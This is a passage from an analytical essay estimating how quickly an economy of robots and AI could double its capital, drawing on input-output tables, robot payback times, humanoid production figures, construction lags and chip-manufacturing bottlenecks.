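The tables give amounts in dollars, but growth depends on physical quantities. This matters less here than in the one-sector formula. If the price of steel doubled in the two-industry example, many entries in the matrices would change, but the growth rate would still be 0.50. A dollar's worth of steel is a unit of measurement, like a ton, and Ochoa uses it that way. A monopolist's markup doesn't change the growth rate either, if every buyer pays it.

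Errors arise when buyers pay different prices for the same product. If smelters pay half as much per kilowatt-hour as other customers, a dollar buys them twice as much electricity as the table implies. The calculation then assigns too few power plants to metal production and overestimates the growth rate.

A sector can also mix unlike products. The 2017 tables combine iron mining with precious-metal mining, so the ore a steel mill buys is assigned the average capital needs of iron and gold mines. Chip factories share a single capital figure with the rest of the electronics industry, which probably understates how much capital they need. Such errors can raise or lower the estimated growth rate, but the comparison between 45 and 398 sectors suggests that averaging lowers it overall.

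### Errors that make the estimate too low

The main reason to expect faster growth than these estimates is that they assume fixed recipes, with each industry using the same mix of inputs as today. American firms chose their methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap to finance, whereas in a machine economy labour would be cheap and capital expensive to finance. Their purchases also include things that only human workers need, such as offices and staff lunches. When Binder's sequel allows recipes to change, using only methods that exist or existed in the past, the estimated growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year.

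Recipes have changed before. The sequel finds that the American growth rate, calculated with free labour, has more than halved since 1947, as firms replaced workers with machinery. Ochoa found that the same rate fell sharply between 1947 and 1958, rose until 1967 and then fell again. The 2017 figure therefore reflects the production methods of that year, not a permanent limit.

The tables also describe average plants. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant that outperforms 90% of the others produces about 50% more per unit of input than the average plant. Binder assumes better management could eliminate only about a third of the measured spread between plants, since the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error.

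The depreciation estimate may also be too high. Much of it reflects obsolescence, the value equipment loses when something better appears, and that would not happen in an economy with fixed technology.

### Errors that make the estimate too high

Binder assumes that equipment wears out at the same yearly rate no matter how heavily it is used. That is reasonable for buildings and pipelines, which mostly weather and corrode, but machines with moving parts wear out with use. If all depreciation rose in proportion to output, the free-labour growth rate would fall from 0.85 to about 0.83 at emergency utilisation and from 1.38 to about 1.29 with continuous running.

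The valuation of old equipment could matter more, because Binder's capital figures are net of depreciation. An old lathe counts for less than a new one even if it cuts as much metal, but an expanding economy has to build new lathes at full cost. If the average machine has lost half its value but still works like new, the figures include only half the capital that expansion would need. A fast-growing economy has few old machines, so lower replacement costs would offset part of this error.

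K also leaves out land and inventories, and inventories would have to grow along with everything else.

Even for equipment and buildings, the capital data are uncertain. Statisticians estimate most capital stocks by adding up past investment and subtracting what they think has worn out. Ochoa warned that the results depend heavily on assumptions about how long assets last, and that those assumptions were unreliable. In the steel and machines example, if every industry needed 20% more capital than the table shows, the growth rate would fall from 0.50 to 0.40 and the doubling time would rise from 1.4 to 1.7 years.

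## How quickly a robot pays for itself

Estimates based on the price of a robot give much shorter times than estimates based on whole industries. Dividing the robot's price by the value of the work it does in a year gives its payback time. Binder calculates six weeks, as mentioned earlier, and Davidson and Hadshar calculate five months, but a fleet of robots would take longer than that to double.

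### Five months or six weeks

In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar imagine that humanoid robots able to do every physical task appear tomorrow at today's prices, with unlimited AI to direct them. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and, they assume, gets twice as much done per hour as the average worker, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. Binder instead values the robot's work at $30 an hour for every hour of the year.

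| | Davidson and Hadshar | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| Robot price | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Working time | Three full-time shifts | All 8,760 hours of the year |
| Output per hour | Twice the average worker's | Same as a worker's |
| Value of a year's work | $240,000 | $263,000 |
| Payback time | 5 months | 6 weeks |

The estimates of the value of a robot's work over a year differ by only a tenth, so nearly all of the gap in payback time comes from the robot's price. Davidson and Hadshar chose $100,000 from a range of $30,000 to $150,000 for humanoids on sale in 2025. Prices across that range give payback times from six weeks to seven and a half months. Binder's $30,000 is a guess at what a mass-produced humanoid would cost, based on the similarity between its parts and a car's.

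Both versions assume a robot at least as capable as a person. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, quotes the founder of the robot maker UBTech as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". A $100,000 robot that worked three shifts at half a person's pace would produce $60,000 a year and take 20 months to earn back its price.

A robot also needs computing to control it, which Davidson and Hadshar treat as free. Binder prices a server with eight AI chips at $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the data centre. If matching a human brain takes a million billion calculations per second, one server can run 30 robots around the clock or replace about 130 people who work ordinary hours. Binder estimates that this computing pays for itself in about a week. At the $70,000 a year per worker that Binder uses elsewhere, the payback time is 11 days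 for the server alone and 17 days with its share of the data centre.

Each robot's share of the data centre costs about $14,000, which lengthens the payback time of Binder's robot from six weeks to two months. The plausible range for the brain's computing power spans four orders of magnitude. If replacing a worker took 100 times as much computing, the data centre would take more than four years to pay for itself.

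### Why the fleet would take longer to double

A robot costs more when its makers must also copy the factory that builds it. Suppose a $1 billion factory makes 10,000 robots a year, and its owner spreads the cost over ten years of production. Each robot's price then includes $10,000 for the factory. But once the existing factories are full, doubling the number of robots every year also means doubling the number of factories every year. Each new factory's $1 billion must then be divided among one year's robots instead of ten years' robots, which comes to $100,000 each.

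Davidson and Hadshar account for this by multiplying the factory's part of the price by the number of years over which owners normally spread the factory's cost, divided by the doubling time. If owners spread the cost over ten years, a two-year doubling time makes this part five times as expensive. A robot also produces 4.8 times as much value in two years as in five months (their note gives six times), so the extra value roughly covers the extra cost.

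This comparison treats the whole price of the robot as payment for factories, though much of it pays for other things. If f is the share that pays for factories and equipment, N is the number of years over which owners spread that cost, and T is the payback time at today's price, then the doubling time D is roughly:

D = T × (1 − f + f × N/D)

If a robot pays for itself in five months and the factories' cost is spread over ten years, the doubling time D is 2.0 years when factories account for the robot's whole price and 1.2 years when they account for a quarter of it. With Binder's payback time of six weeks, D falls to 1.1 years and seven months, respectively. The payback times differ by a factor of 3.7, but the doubling times differ by a factor of only about two, because each robot has to cover more of the factories' cost when doubling is faster.

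Building faster also raises costs. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build, and Davidson and Hadshar argue that doubling the fleet in five months would mean building factories in weeks, 50 times faster than now. That speedup looks exaggerated, since a factory built in two months would leave three months for making robots. Even that would be 6 to 12 times faster than usual, and very expensive. Davidson and Hadshar think both problems become minor at a doubling time of about two years, and they raise their estimate from five months to between one and two years.

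They then lower their estimate of the doubling time again. Part of a robot's price pays engineers, managers and other people whose work AI could do. They reason that if this is half the price, removing it would halve the doubling time, to about a year or less. But under the formula, halving every cost, including factories, shortens the doubling time only from 2.0 years to 1.4, or from 1.2 years to 0.8. A year is still a fair summary of that range, but "or less" is harder to justify.

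The start could be faster because people would help to build the robots and existing factories could switch to making them. After these adjustments, Davidson and Hadshar give a doubling time on the order of a year in their main text, but "a few years" at the end of their appendix. They trust this method less than their estimate from the value of factories. Binder's input-output estimate for the whole economy, nine months to 1.2 years, is close to the figure in their main text.

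Wages would also fall as robots multiplied, which would lengthen the payback time. If robots increased the world's supply of labour tenfold while other capital stayed the same, the Cobb–Douglas formula with a capital share of one-third implies that wages would fall by 54%. A five-month payback would become 11 months, or somewhat less if lower wages also made robots cheaper. This would take a long time to matter across the whole economy. The world has 3.6 billion workers, so if each robot did the work of six people, a tenfold increase would take more than 5 billion robots.

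A short payback time is therefore better evidence about the incentive to build robots than about how fast they can be built. If a robot earned back its price in a few months, investors would want to build as many as they could, but factory capacity would still limit the number.

### What humanoid robots cost now

Robot prices have fallen quickly since these calculations. Unitree, one of the largest makers, sold its humanoids for an average of 593,000 yuan in 2023 and 167,000 yuan (about $25,000) in the first nine months of 2025, according to *Humanoide Roboter erobern den Massenmarkt* (2026), an article on the Chinese market. It lists the cheapest consumer model at 9,998 yuan (about $1,500) and one industrial model at 89,900 yuan. TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026) reports that a Shenzhen maker gives a similar figure, about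 $15,000, for a robot that can do practical tasks.

Unitree's gross margin on humanoids was 62.9%, according to KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?*, which implies that the average robot it sold in those nine months cost about $9,000 to make.

Binder's figure of $30,000 therefore no longer looks optimistic for a humanoid body. It may still be optimistic for one that can do every manual job, since many of the cheap models are small machines for research and entertainment. Dexterous hands could add a lot to the cost, as Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand.

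### How fast production is growing

Denain and Rivière's Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) estimates how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how quickly yearly production has been doubling.

| Robot type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
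| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid production has kept growing at about this pace in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year, a rise of nearly 300% from a year earlier. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that IDC, another research firm, counts nearly 25,000, a rise of 432%. These growth rates imply doubling times of about six and five months, respectively.

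The totals are less certain. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 in the same six months.

Growth may have slowed a little since then. Counterpoint counted just over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 over nine months, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Compared with the average quarter in the first half, the third-quarter figure implies doubling in about eight months. In *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), IDC forecasts slower growth over the longer run, reaching 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, which means doubling about once a year.

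### Why this growth is not self-replication

The six-month doubling time has almost nothing to do with the five-month payback and doesn't confirm it, because the work of existing robots isn't paying for new ones. More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and only 13% to manufacturing, according to Counterpoint Research. A robot that performs in an amusement park may earn money for its owner, but it does not make motors or build factories. Most of the industrial humanoids are still in trials.

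People and ordinary machines make the robots, in an economy far larger than the robot industry, so robot production can grow quickly without much growth in the industries that supply it. For example, humanoids use reducers, which are sets of gears that lower a motor's speed and increase its turning force. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough high-precision reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of them went into robots. The 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 needed about 3% of that supply. After five more doublings, humanoid production would need all of it and could then grow only as fast as reducer production, unless designers found a way to use fewer reducers.

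Output of a single product can grow very fast without self-replication. During the Second World War, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling every eight months, as the country moved factories and workers from other products to aircraft. Production of smartphones and solar panels has also doubled about every two years.

Denain and Rivière use such cases to estimate how fast people could increase robot production if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume people run the factories throughout and leave out robots that build robots, so their figures describe the period before self-replication matters. They expect production to speed up once robots can help build factories and make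 components.

### Converting the car industry

Benjamin Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reaches a far higher number by estimating how many robots existing car factories could make. The world produces about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each weigh 135 billion kg. If converted factories could produce half that weight in humanoid robots, at about 80 kg each, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks this might take less than five years.

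Todd also expects robot prices to fall steeply as production grows. If each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, as it did for solar panels, ten doublings would bring a $100,000 robot down to about $10,000.

Todd assumes that humanoid production was 10,000 a year in early 2025. Reaching a billion a year from there takes almost 17 doublings. Without the car factories, that would take 17 years at one doubling a year. Getting there in five years would require production to double every 3.6 months, which is faster than humanoid production is growing now and much faster than wartime aircraft production grew.

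Weight is probably the wrong measure for this comparison. Denain and Rivière estimate from the plans for one American robot factory that a plant can make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a car factory. By floor area, the world's car factories could make about 80 million humanoids a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. That estimate is rough, because the robot factory has so far produced only a small fraction of what its owner plans. Car factories also aren't equipped to make reducers, which are precision parts, and a billion humanoids would need about 2,000 times as many of them as today's production can supply.

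Todd acknowledges that some component could delay production, and that the scale-up could take much longer than five years. He also guesses that advanced AI could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than past industrial expansions, partly because robots could work on new factories day and night. But the car industry can be converted only once, so the fleet's later growth would depend on how quickly new factories could be built. Todd's lower bound for that growth is 30% a year, a rate many large companies have sustained, which would double production every 2.6 years.

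## Construction and process times

Robots could do much of the work of building a factory faster than people do. Adding more machines would allow more projects at once but wouldn't necessarily finish any of them sooner, because some steps take a fixed time and others have to be done in order. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength however many mixers pour it, and crews can't install equipment before the building exists.

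Forethought gives this lag as one reason to expect robots and factories to multiply more slowly than AI software improves. How much the lag lengthens the doubling time depends on how fast the economy would otherwise grow.

### The cost of waiting

In today's economy, a two-year delay in completing a factory raises its effective cost by only about 10% if capital costs 5% a year, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. But in an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 per year, the rest of the capital stock would multiply almost fivefold while the factory was unfinished.

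A one-sector model shows the size of the effect. Suppose an economy reinvests all its output and nothing wears out. Let a be the yearly output per unit of capital, so that the payback time is 1/a, and let L be the lag in years. The capital that enters service today is the output of L years ago, when the stock K was smaller:

dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

If the stock grows steadily at rate g, then L years ago it was exp(−gL) times its present size, where exp(x) means e^x. Dividing both sides by the present stock gives:

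g = a × exp(−gL)

Since g appears on both sides of the equation, the simplest way to solve it is to try values until the sides agree. With a = 1 and a two-year lag, g is 0.43, and the stock doubles in 1.6 years instead of 0.7. With a = 10 and a six-month lag, g is 2.65, and doubling takes about three months instead of 25 days. The six-month lag is only a quarter as long, but it slows growth by a larger factor because, without lags, the second economy would grow ten times as fast as the first.

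| Yearly output per unit of capital (a) | Doubling time with no lag | With a six-month lag | With a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 11.8 months | 19.5 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 3.1 months | 7.5 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 1.5 months | 4.2 months |

The capital stock can double in less time than the lag between starting a new unit and having it ready, because existing capital starts many units before the first are ready. But with a lag, improving the machines brings quickly diminishing returns. A hundredfold increase in output per unit of capital makes doubling 100 times faster if there is no lag, but less than five times faster if the lag is two years.

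If the economy grows only a little during one lag, g stays close to a, and more productive capital speeds up growth almost in proportion. If it grows severalfold during one lag, the length of the lag affects growth more than productivity does, because in the rearranged equation g = ln(a/g)/L, a appears only inside a logarithm, while L divides the whole expression. The changeover comes at gL = 1, when the economy grows 2.7-fold during one lag. For a six-month lag, that means a doubling time of about four months.

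### How long the steps take

Some of the durations below come from *Why AGI May not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a post by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory. Others come from Binder's two papers on growth rates, and one comes from *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2024), a study of American building projects.

| Step | Time today | What sets it | Source |
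|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete reaching full strength | About 1 month | Chemistry | Samsung engineer |
| Curing precast concrete parts | 2 weeks | Chemistry | Binder's sequel |
| Running new equipment to reveal faults that take time to appear | Weeks to months | Physics | Samsung engineer |
| Processing a wafer of advanced chips | 90 days | Physics and current practice | Binder's sequel |
| Building most factories | 1–2 years | Current practice | *The AI Industrial Explosion* |
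| Building Tesla's Shanghai car factory | 168 days | Current practice at its fastest | *The AI Industrial Explosion* |
| Building an advanced chip factory | 2–4 years | Current practice | Samsung engineer |
| Planning a US commercial building | About 1.5 years | Current practice | Glancy and colleagues |
| Getting a large power transformer | Several years, including 3 months to make it | Backlog of orders | Binder's sequel |
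| Getting a ship | Several years, including 12 months to build the hull | Backlog of orders | Binder's sequel |

More of the long durations come from current practice than from chemistry. Furnace linings, like concrete, need time to cure. Crews have to dry and heat a new lining slowly or trapped steam will crack it. Binder's sequel treats this curing time as a minimum that extra labour can't shorten. Ordinary production is quicker, taking about three days for steel, a week for aluminium and one to three weeks for most manufactured goods.

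Backlogs result from a shortage of capacity. A transformer ordered today takes years to arrive because earlier orders are filled first, and more transformer factories would shorten the wait to about three months. Binder therefore leaves backlogs out of the sustained growth rate, although they would delay an economy just beginning to expand.

It is less clear how far machines could shorten wafer processing. Binder assumes that advanced AI would cut most production times to a third, which would bring a wafer down to about a month. But the Samsung engineer says AI cannot shorten the months a wafer takes.

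### Why the effective lag is about half the construction time

Builders commit a factory's materials gradually over the course of construction. If a factory takes six months to build and materials arrive at a steady pace, the delay before they become useful ranges from six months for the first materials to almost none for the last. The average delay, three months, is the L in the equation. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish structures in three to six months, for an effective lag of roughly two to three months at most.

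Commissioning, the testing and adjustment after construction, adds its full length to the effective lag because the whole factory has been built but is not yet in production. A one-year build followed by six months of commissioning has an effective lag of 12 months, half of it from commissioning. Planning adds very little because it ties up almost no steel or machinery, and planners who know the economy will keep growing can start early. The year and a half of planning that Glancy and colleagues found would mainly delay the start of an expansion. They also found that developers abandon about a third of projects during planning.

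### How much lags slow a whole economy

Binder's calculation for the United States applies separate lags to structures and equipment by multiplying each industry's need for each type of capital by exp(gL), where g is the growth rate and L is the lag. Because g is also the result of the calculation, Binder guesses a growth rate, solves the equation and repeats with the new rate until it stops changing. The table gives the results at emergency utilisation, including robots and computing but not costlier mining.

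| Effective lag for equipment | Structures: no lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Even in the worst case, the economy doubles in 1.5 years instead of 10.5 months. That case is very pessimistic about buildings, because its effective lag of two years means a typical structure takes four years to build. Delaying equipment slows growth about as much as delaying structures by the same amount, since each makes up roughly half of the capital in the fastest-growing mix.

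With a = 0.79 and a six-month lag for everything, the one-sector equation gives a growth rate of 0.59, close to Binder's 0.58 for 398 sectors.

Binder's sequel uses a separate lag for each sector. It also allows time to produce and ship materials and, in 19 industries including metals, chemicals and chips, to commission new plants. In the scenario with advanced AI, Binder removes all time spent on regulation and administration, cuts commissioning times to about a third, and assumes that construction matches the fastest examples on record, but keeps the curing time of concrete unchanged. The resulting growth rate is 0.68, close to the 0.66 in the table for lags of six months and five weeks.

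These losses are fairly small because the economy grows little during each lag. In the one-sector equation, an average lag of four months lowers a growth rate of 0.79 by 19%, a rate of 2 by 35%, and a rate of 10 by two-thirds. Lags therefore matter much more for claims that an economy could double in weeks than for claims that it could double in a year.

### Whether chip production would hold back everything else

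Robots and AI workers need chips, and advanced chip factories are slow to expand. The Samsung engineer estimates that one factory costs $10–25 billion, mostly for hundreds or thousands of specialised machines. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and which only ASML makes. Each takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation, and ASML's suppliers would have to expand before it could make many more.

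A finished chip factory needs another one to two years to raise its yield, the share of its chips that work. Engineers change a setting, run wafers through thousands of steps and look for defects. A change at one step can cause a fault hundreds of steps later. AI could analyse the defects faster, but it would still have to wait for the wafers to be processed.

The engineer concludes that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to only 17% or 18% over the next two to three years. The engineer says the size of this increase is ultimately a guess. At 17% or 18% a year, capacity would take more than four years to double. Humanoid robots would add little, because machines already do nearly everything in these factories except maintenance and repair.

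Lead times may also lengthen as the industry grows. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. That estimate is for ever larger investments by AI companies, so it may not apply to a machine economy, which could build more factories of the same size. Local conditions also cause some delays. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* reports that a shortage of experienced crews is lengthening construction in the United States and Europe.

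Binder doubts that chips would limit sustained growth. In forum replies posted as djbinder, Binder argues that chip production needs only a small share of the economy's capital, even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by expanding the industry early. Binder concedes that the problem could be hidden inside a larger sector of the input-output tables. If AI workers needed 1,000 times as much computing as expected, chips could slow growth considerably until AI became more efficient.

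The two sides are partly answering different questions. The engineer asks how fast chip production could grow over the next few years from today's factories, while Binder asks how fast an economy could grow once it had the right mix of industries. Output can also grow quickly despite long lead times. If a lithography machine takes nine months to build and install, a company with ten times the workshops and suppliers can deliver ten times as many machines in the same nine months. The engineer would reconsider if ASML could triple its output within two years.

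If chip production could not grow faster than 18% a year, the rest of the economy would eventually have to slow to that rate or use fewer chips per unit of output. It could reduce its need for chips somewhat, since many applications don't require the most advanced ones and the computing needed for a given AI task keeps falling.

The one-sector equation can show what happens if chip factories are slow to build but can expand without limit. Suppose they make up 2% of all capital and have an effective lag of three years, from a four-year build and one year of raising yields. All other capital has a lag of four months. The equation becomes:

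g × [0.98 × exp(g/3) + 0.02 × exp(3g)] = a

| Growth rate without lags (a) | Doubling time if all capital has a four-month lag | If chip factories have a three-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 13 months | 14 months |
| 2 | 6.4 months | 7.8 months |
| 10 | 2.5 months | 4.7 months |

The 2% share is illustrative, but changing it has little effect on the result for an economy that doubles in about a year. If chip factories made up 10% of capital, the doubling time in the top row would be 16 months. Binder's argument therefore seems right for growth at that speed, but much weaker for an economy that doubles every few months.

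The difference comes from how far ahead the economy has to build. At the growth rate in the top row, the economy grows sixfold in three years, so it must always be starting six times as many chip factories as its current size requires. At the rate in the bottom row, it must start about 200 times as many. Today's chipmakers have not built ahead on even the smaller scale, so a chip shortage could limit growth in the first few years even if it had little effect later.

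## Redesigning production for speed with known methods

Binder's sequel raises the input-output estimate of the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year by letting industries choose methods that suit robot labour. At that rate, the economy would double in four to eight months. The estimate combines several changes, none of which requires new technology.

### How fast growth changes the cheapest method

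Today's production methods suit expensive labour and cheap finance. In a machine economy, Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage, but tying up capital would cost much more. If the economy doubles every year, a dollar of steel put into new factories becomes two dollars of factories a year later, so a project that returns 5% is a poor use of steel. Owners should therefore use the growth rate as the interest rate when they compare methods.

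Suppose a factory can choose between two machines that produce the same amount each year. One costs $100,000 and lasts 30 years, and the other costs $40,000 and lasts 4 years. At interest rate r, paying off a machine that costs P over its life of n years takes P × r/(1 − exp(−rn)) per year.

| | $100,000 machine, 30 years | $40,000 machine, 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost at 5% interest | $6,400 | $11,000 |
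| Yearly cost at a growth rate of 0.70 | $70,000 | $29,800 |

At an interest rate of 5%, the durable machine is clearly the better buy. At 70%, it costs more than twice as much per year as the cheap one. The two cost the same at about 12%.

The durable machine is the worse investment because its later years add little to its value. At a growth rate of 0.70 a year, the economy grows more than a billion-fold in 30 years, and the machine's first four years account for 94% of its value. If an economy consisted only of durable machines, each making $70,000 of new machines a year, switching to the cheap kind would raise its growth rate from 0.70 to 1.75 and cut its doubling time from a year to about five months.

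Dercuano's *Self replication changes* similarly argues that, for single self-copying machines, ease of fabrication matters more than a long life, and recycling replaces many repairs. However, machines that usually break before they have copied themselves cannot multiply.

### Removing what only people need

With robots, computing and lags included, 2017 methods give a growth rate of 0.68 at emergency utilisation. Binder goes through the tables line by line and removes whatever exists only because people do the work, including offices, shops, staff lunches and payroll departments. Factory buildings become 10% cheaper because they no longer need washrooms and car parks, as do vehicles because they no longer need drivers' cabs.

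These cuts raise the growth rate to 0.88, a doubling time of nine and a half months. Cutting offices, both owned and rented, saves the most. Offices also take a long time to build, so an economy without them has less capital tied up in unfinished buildings.

Binder is more confident in this change than in any of the others, which seems right, because an automated mine doesn't need a canteen. The weakest part is Binder's rough guess at how much of the work of lawyers, accountants and managers exists to manage employees and how much would remain in a firm run by AI.

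### Bringing average plants closer to the best

Binder thinks AI could close a third of the productivity gap between plants, the part that comes from differences in management practices, research, information technology and workers' education. Closing that part would raise an average manufacturer's output per unit of input by roughly 12%. Binder assumes 10% for other industries.

The effect on growth depends on what the better plants save. If they mostly save labour, copying them adds little to growth, because labour is already cheap. If they also save materials and equipment, the gain compounds through the supply chain. Binder assumes an even split, which means getting about 6% more from every input. In the earlier example with steel and machines, that raises the growth rate from 0.50 to 0.55. Nobody has measured the split directly, and Binder expects only a modest gain.

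### Capital that costs less and wears out sooner

Binder needs to know how much faster capital wears out when it is built more cheaply to apply the lesson of the two machines to a whole economy. No data set records this, so Binder assumes that cutting the capital needed per unit of output by a factor of c multiplies yearly wear by c raised to some power. Binder chooses the power that makes today's designs the cheapest at 5% interest.

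The formula becomes unreliable at high growth rates. At a growth rate of 0.70, it implies that a machine that now loses 15% of its value a year should cost a seventh as much and wear out in about six months. Binder considers such results very unrealistic and limits how much cheaper and shorter-lived each type of capital can become. Foundations have to bear a certain load and power lines have to carry a certain current, however short their planned life.

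With these ceilings, shorter-lived capital adds a little under 0.17 to the 0.68 baseline, and about half of that comes from structures other than housing. But the ceilings are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements. Binder expects errors in individual items to matter less for the total, because most capital has a core that designers cannot make much cheaper. As an alternative, Binder tests a uniform 10% cut, but thinks it is probably too cautious.

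### Using more labour with each machine

If labour is cheap, a factory can also use more labour and less machinery. For example, robots can carry parts between simple machine tools and tend each one, whereas a modern plant would install an automatic line.

How far industries would replace machinery with labour depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much the ratio of labour to capital changes when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is one-half, labour must become 16 times cheaper relative to machinery before firms use four times as much of it per machine. In Binder's central case, half of all industries cut their machinery per unit of output by more than half, and half of them more than double their robots and computing.

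This change requires the largest extrapolation from the evidence. Economists estimated these elasticities from small wage changes, and Binder applies them to a wage drop of more than 90%, combined with a large rise in the cost of capital. Binder warns against taking the numbers too seriously. The numbers also depend on cheap robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, machine labour would cost about 80% of today's wages, and using that labour in place of machinery would save much less.

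### Why the maximum rate has fallen since 1947

Past economies provide another way to estimate the effect of using more labour. The maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, so the 1947 economy could have doubled in less than half the time the 2017 economy would need. The rate still falls by more than half after Binder removes offices and everything else that only people need, so the spread of office work does not explain the decline.

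Replacing workers with machines can lower the maximum growth rate even when it cuts costs. Binder gives the example of a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers and a 2017 mill with five. Suppose, for illustration, that both make the same amount of steel, and that the old mill has $10 million of capital and the new one $30 million. If wages are $70,000 and capital costs 10% a year in interest and wear, the old mill costs $4.5 million a year and the new one $3.4 million, so a firm would build the new one. If labour instead costs 8% as much and capital costs 75% a year, the old mill is cheaper, at $7.8 million a year compared with $22.5 million.

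Labour-saving progress of this kind made Americans much richer. It also lowered the maximum growth rate, because that calculation counts all the extra capital but leaves out the labour saved. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder expects China to have a somewhat higher maximum rate than America for the same reason, since its economy is more labour-intensive.

But replacing workers doesn't always take more capital per unit of output. According to Bessen's *More/Better Machines*, an American weaver in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth per hour as one in 1802, using seven or eight power looms instead of one handloom. Each power loom therefore made more than three times as much cloth per hour as a handloom. Capital per yard rose only if a power loom, with its share of the mill and engine, cost over three times as much to build as a handloom.

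Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that better machines account for most of the past growth in American productivity. They estimate that capital's productivity in any given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. This is compatible with Binder's finding, because capital per unit of output can rise even as each machine improves, if machines take over enough work from people. But it suggests that going back to a complete 1947 recipe would mean giving up a lot of good machinery. The best method might often be to use today's machines with more labour, a combination that doesn't appear in any past table.

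The size of the fall is also uncertain. American firms invested little during the Depression, so much of their equipment in 1947 was old, and the capital figures count old equipment at far less than it would cost to replace. Binder also had to use each industry's 1963 holdings to estimate what kinds of capital it held in 1947. The sharp fall that Ochoa found between 1947 and 1958 is consistent with 1947 being an unusual starting year.

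### Choosing recipes from several years

Binder next allows the economy to use recipes from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. The calculation treats each year's economy as an island with its own methods. The 2017 island supplies robots and computing to all the others, and the islands can trade goods that have stayed similar enough, such as electricity and aluminium. Each must provide its own construction and business services, so an aluminium smelter that uses the 1972 recipe needs buildings and legal services produced by 1972 methods.

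Binder found that 97 of the 398 sectors could be compared across at least some of the years. The fastest-growing combination takes most heavy industrial goods from the oldest tables and most machinery from 1987.

The comparison is most reliable for goods measured in tons, kilowatt-hours or similar units. If the islands trade only those, and Binder removes what only people need, the growth rate is 1.12. Including all 97 sectors raises it further, but some of those products have changed over the years, and for others Binder has to compare inflation-adjusted sales.

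The calculation also assumes that plants in every year could extend their running hours by as much as plants in 2017 could. If plants in 1947 already ran closer to their maximum hours, the calculation overstates how fast an economy using their recipes could grow.

### Whether 1947 methods are good enough

By the 1940s, factories could make complicated machines in very large numbers. According to *Machine Tools and Mass Production* (2016), the countries that fought the Second World War built more than 600,000 military aircraft between the early 1930s and the end of the war, and many times that number of advanced aircraft engines. Steel from a 1947 mill would probably be good enough for the frames of buildings, rails, pipes and the heavy beds of machine tools.

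No factory in 1947 could have made a computer chip, because Bell Labs didn't build the first transistor until that December. Binder's calculation avoids this problem by taking all robots and computing from 2017.

For materials, the calculation treats a ton of 1947 steel as equal to a ton of 2017 steel, even when the buyer makes modern electric motors and needs a special grade. A real economy could make demanding grades with modern methods and the rest with old ones, but it would lose part of the gain from using old methods. For machinery, the comparison relies on price indexes. If the indexes miss some of the improvement in machine tools since 1987, the older recipe looks more productive than it was.

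Old methods have other disadvantages that the growth rate doesn't show. Older plants burned more fuel per ton of steel or kilowatt-hour of electricity. Some of the capital industry has added since 1947 cleans smoke and waste water, and an economy that left it out would pollute more.

### How much the changes add up to

The table shows the combined effect of the changes. Every figure assumes full reinvestment, emergency utilisation and construction at the fastest speeds on record, and none includes costlier mining. All rows except the first exclude things that only people need.

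| Production methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods with robots | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without things that only people need | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also better management, shorter-lived capital and more labour per machine | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Older recipes, only for goods compared in reliable physical units | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
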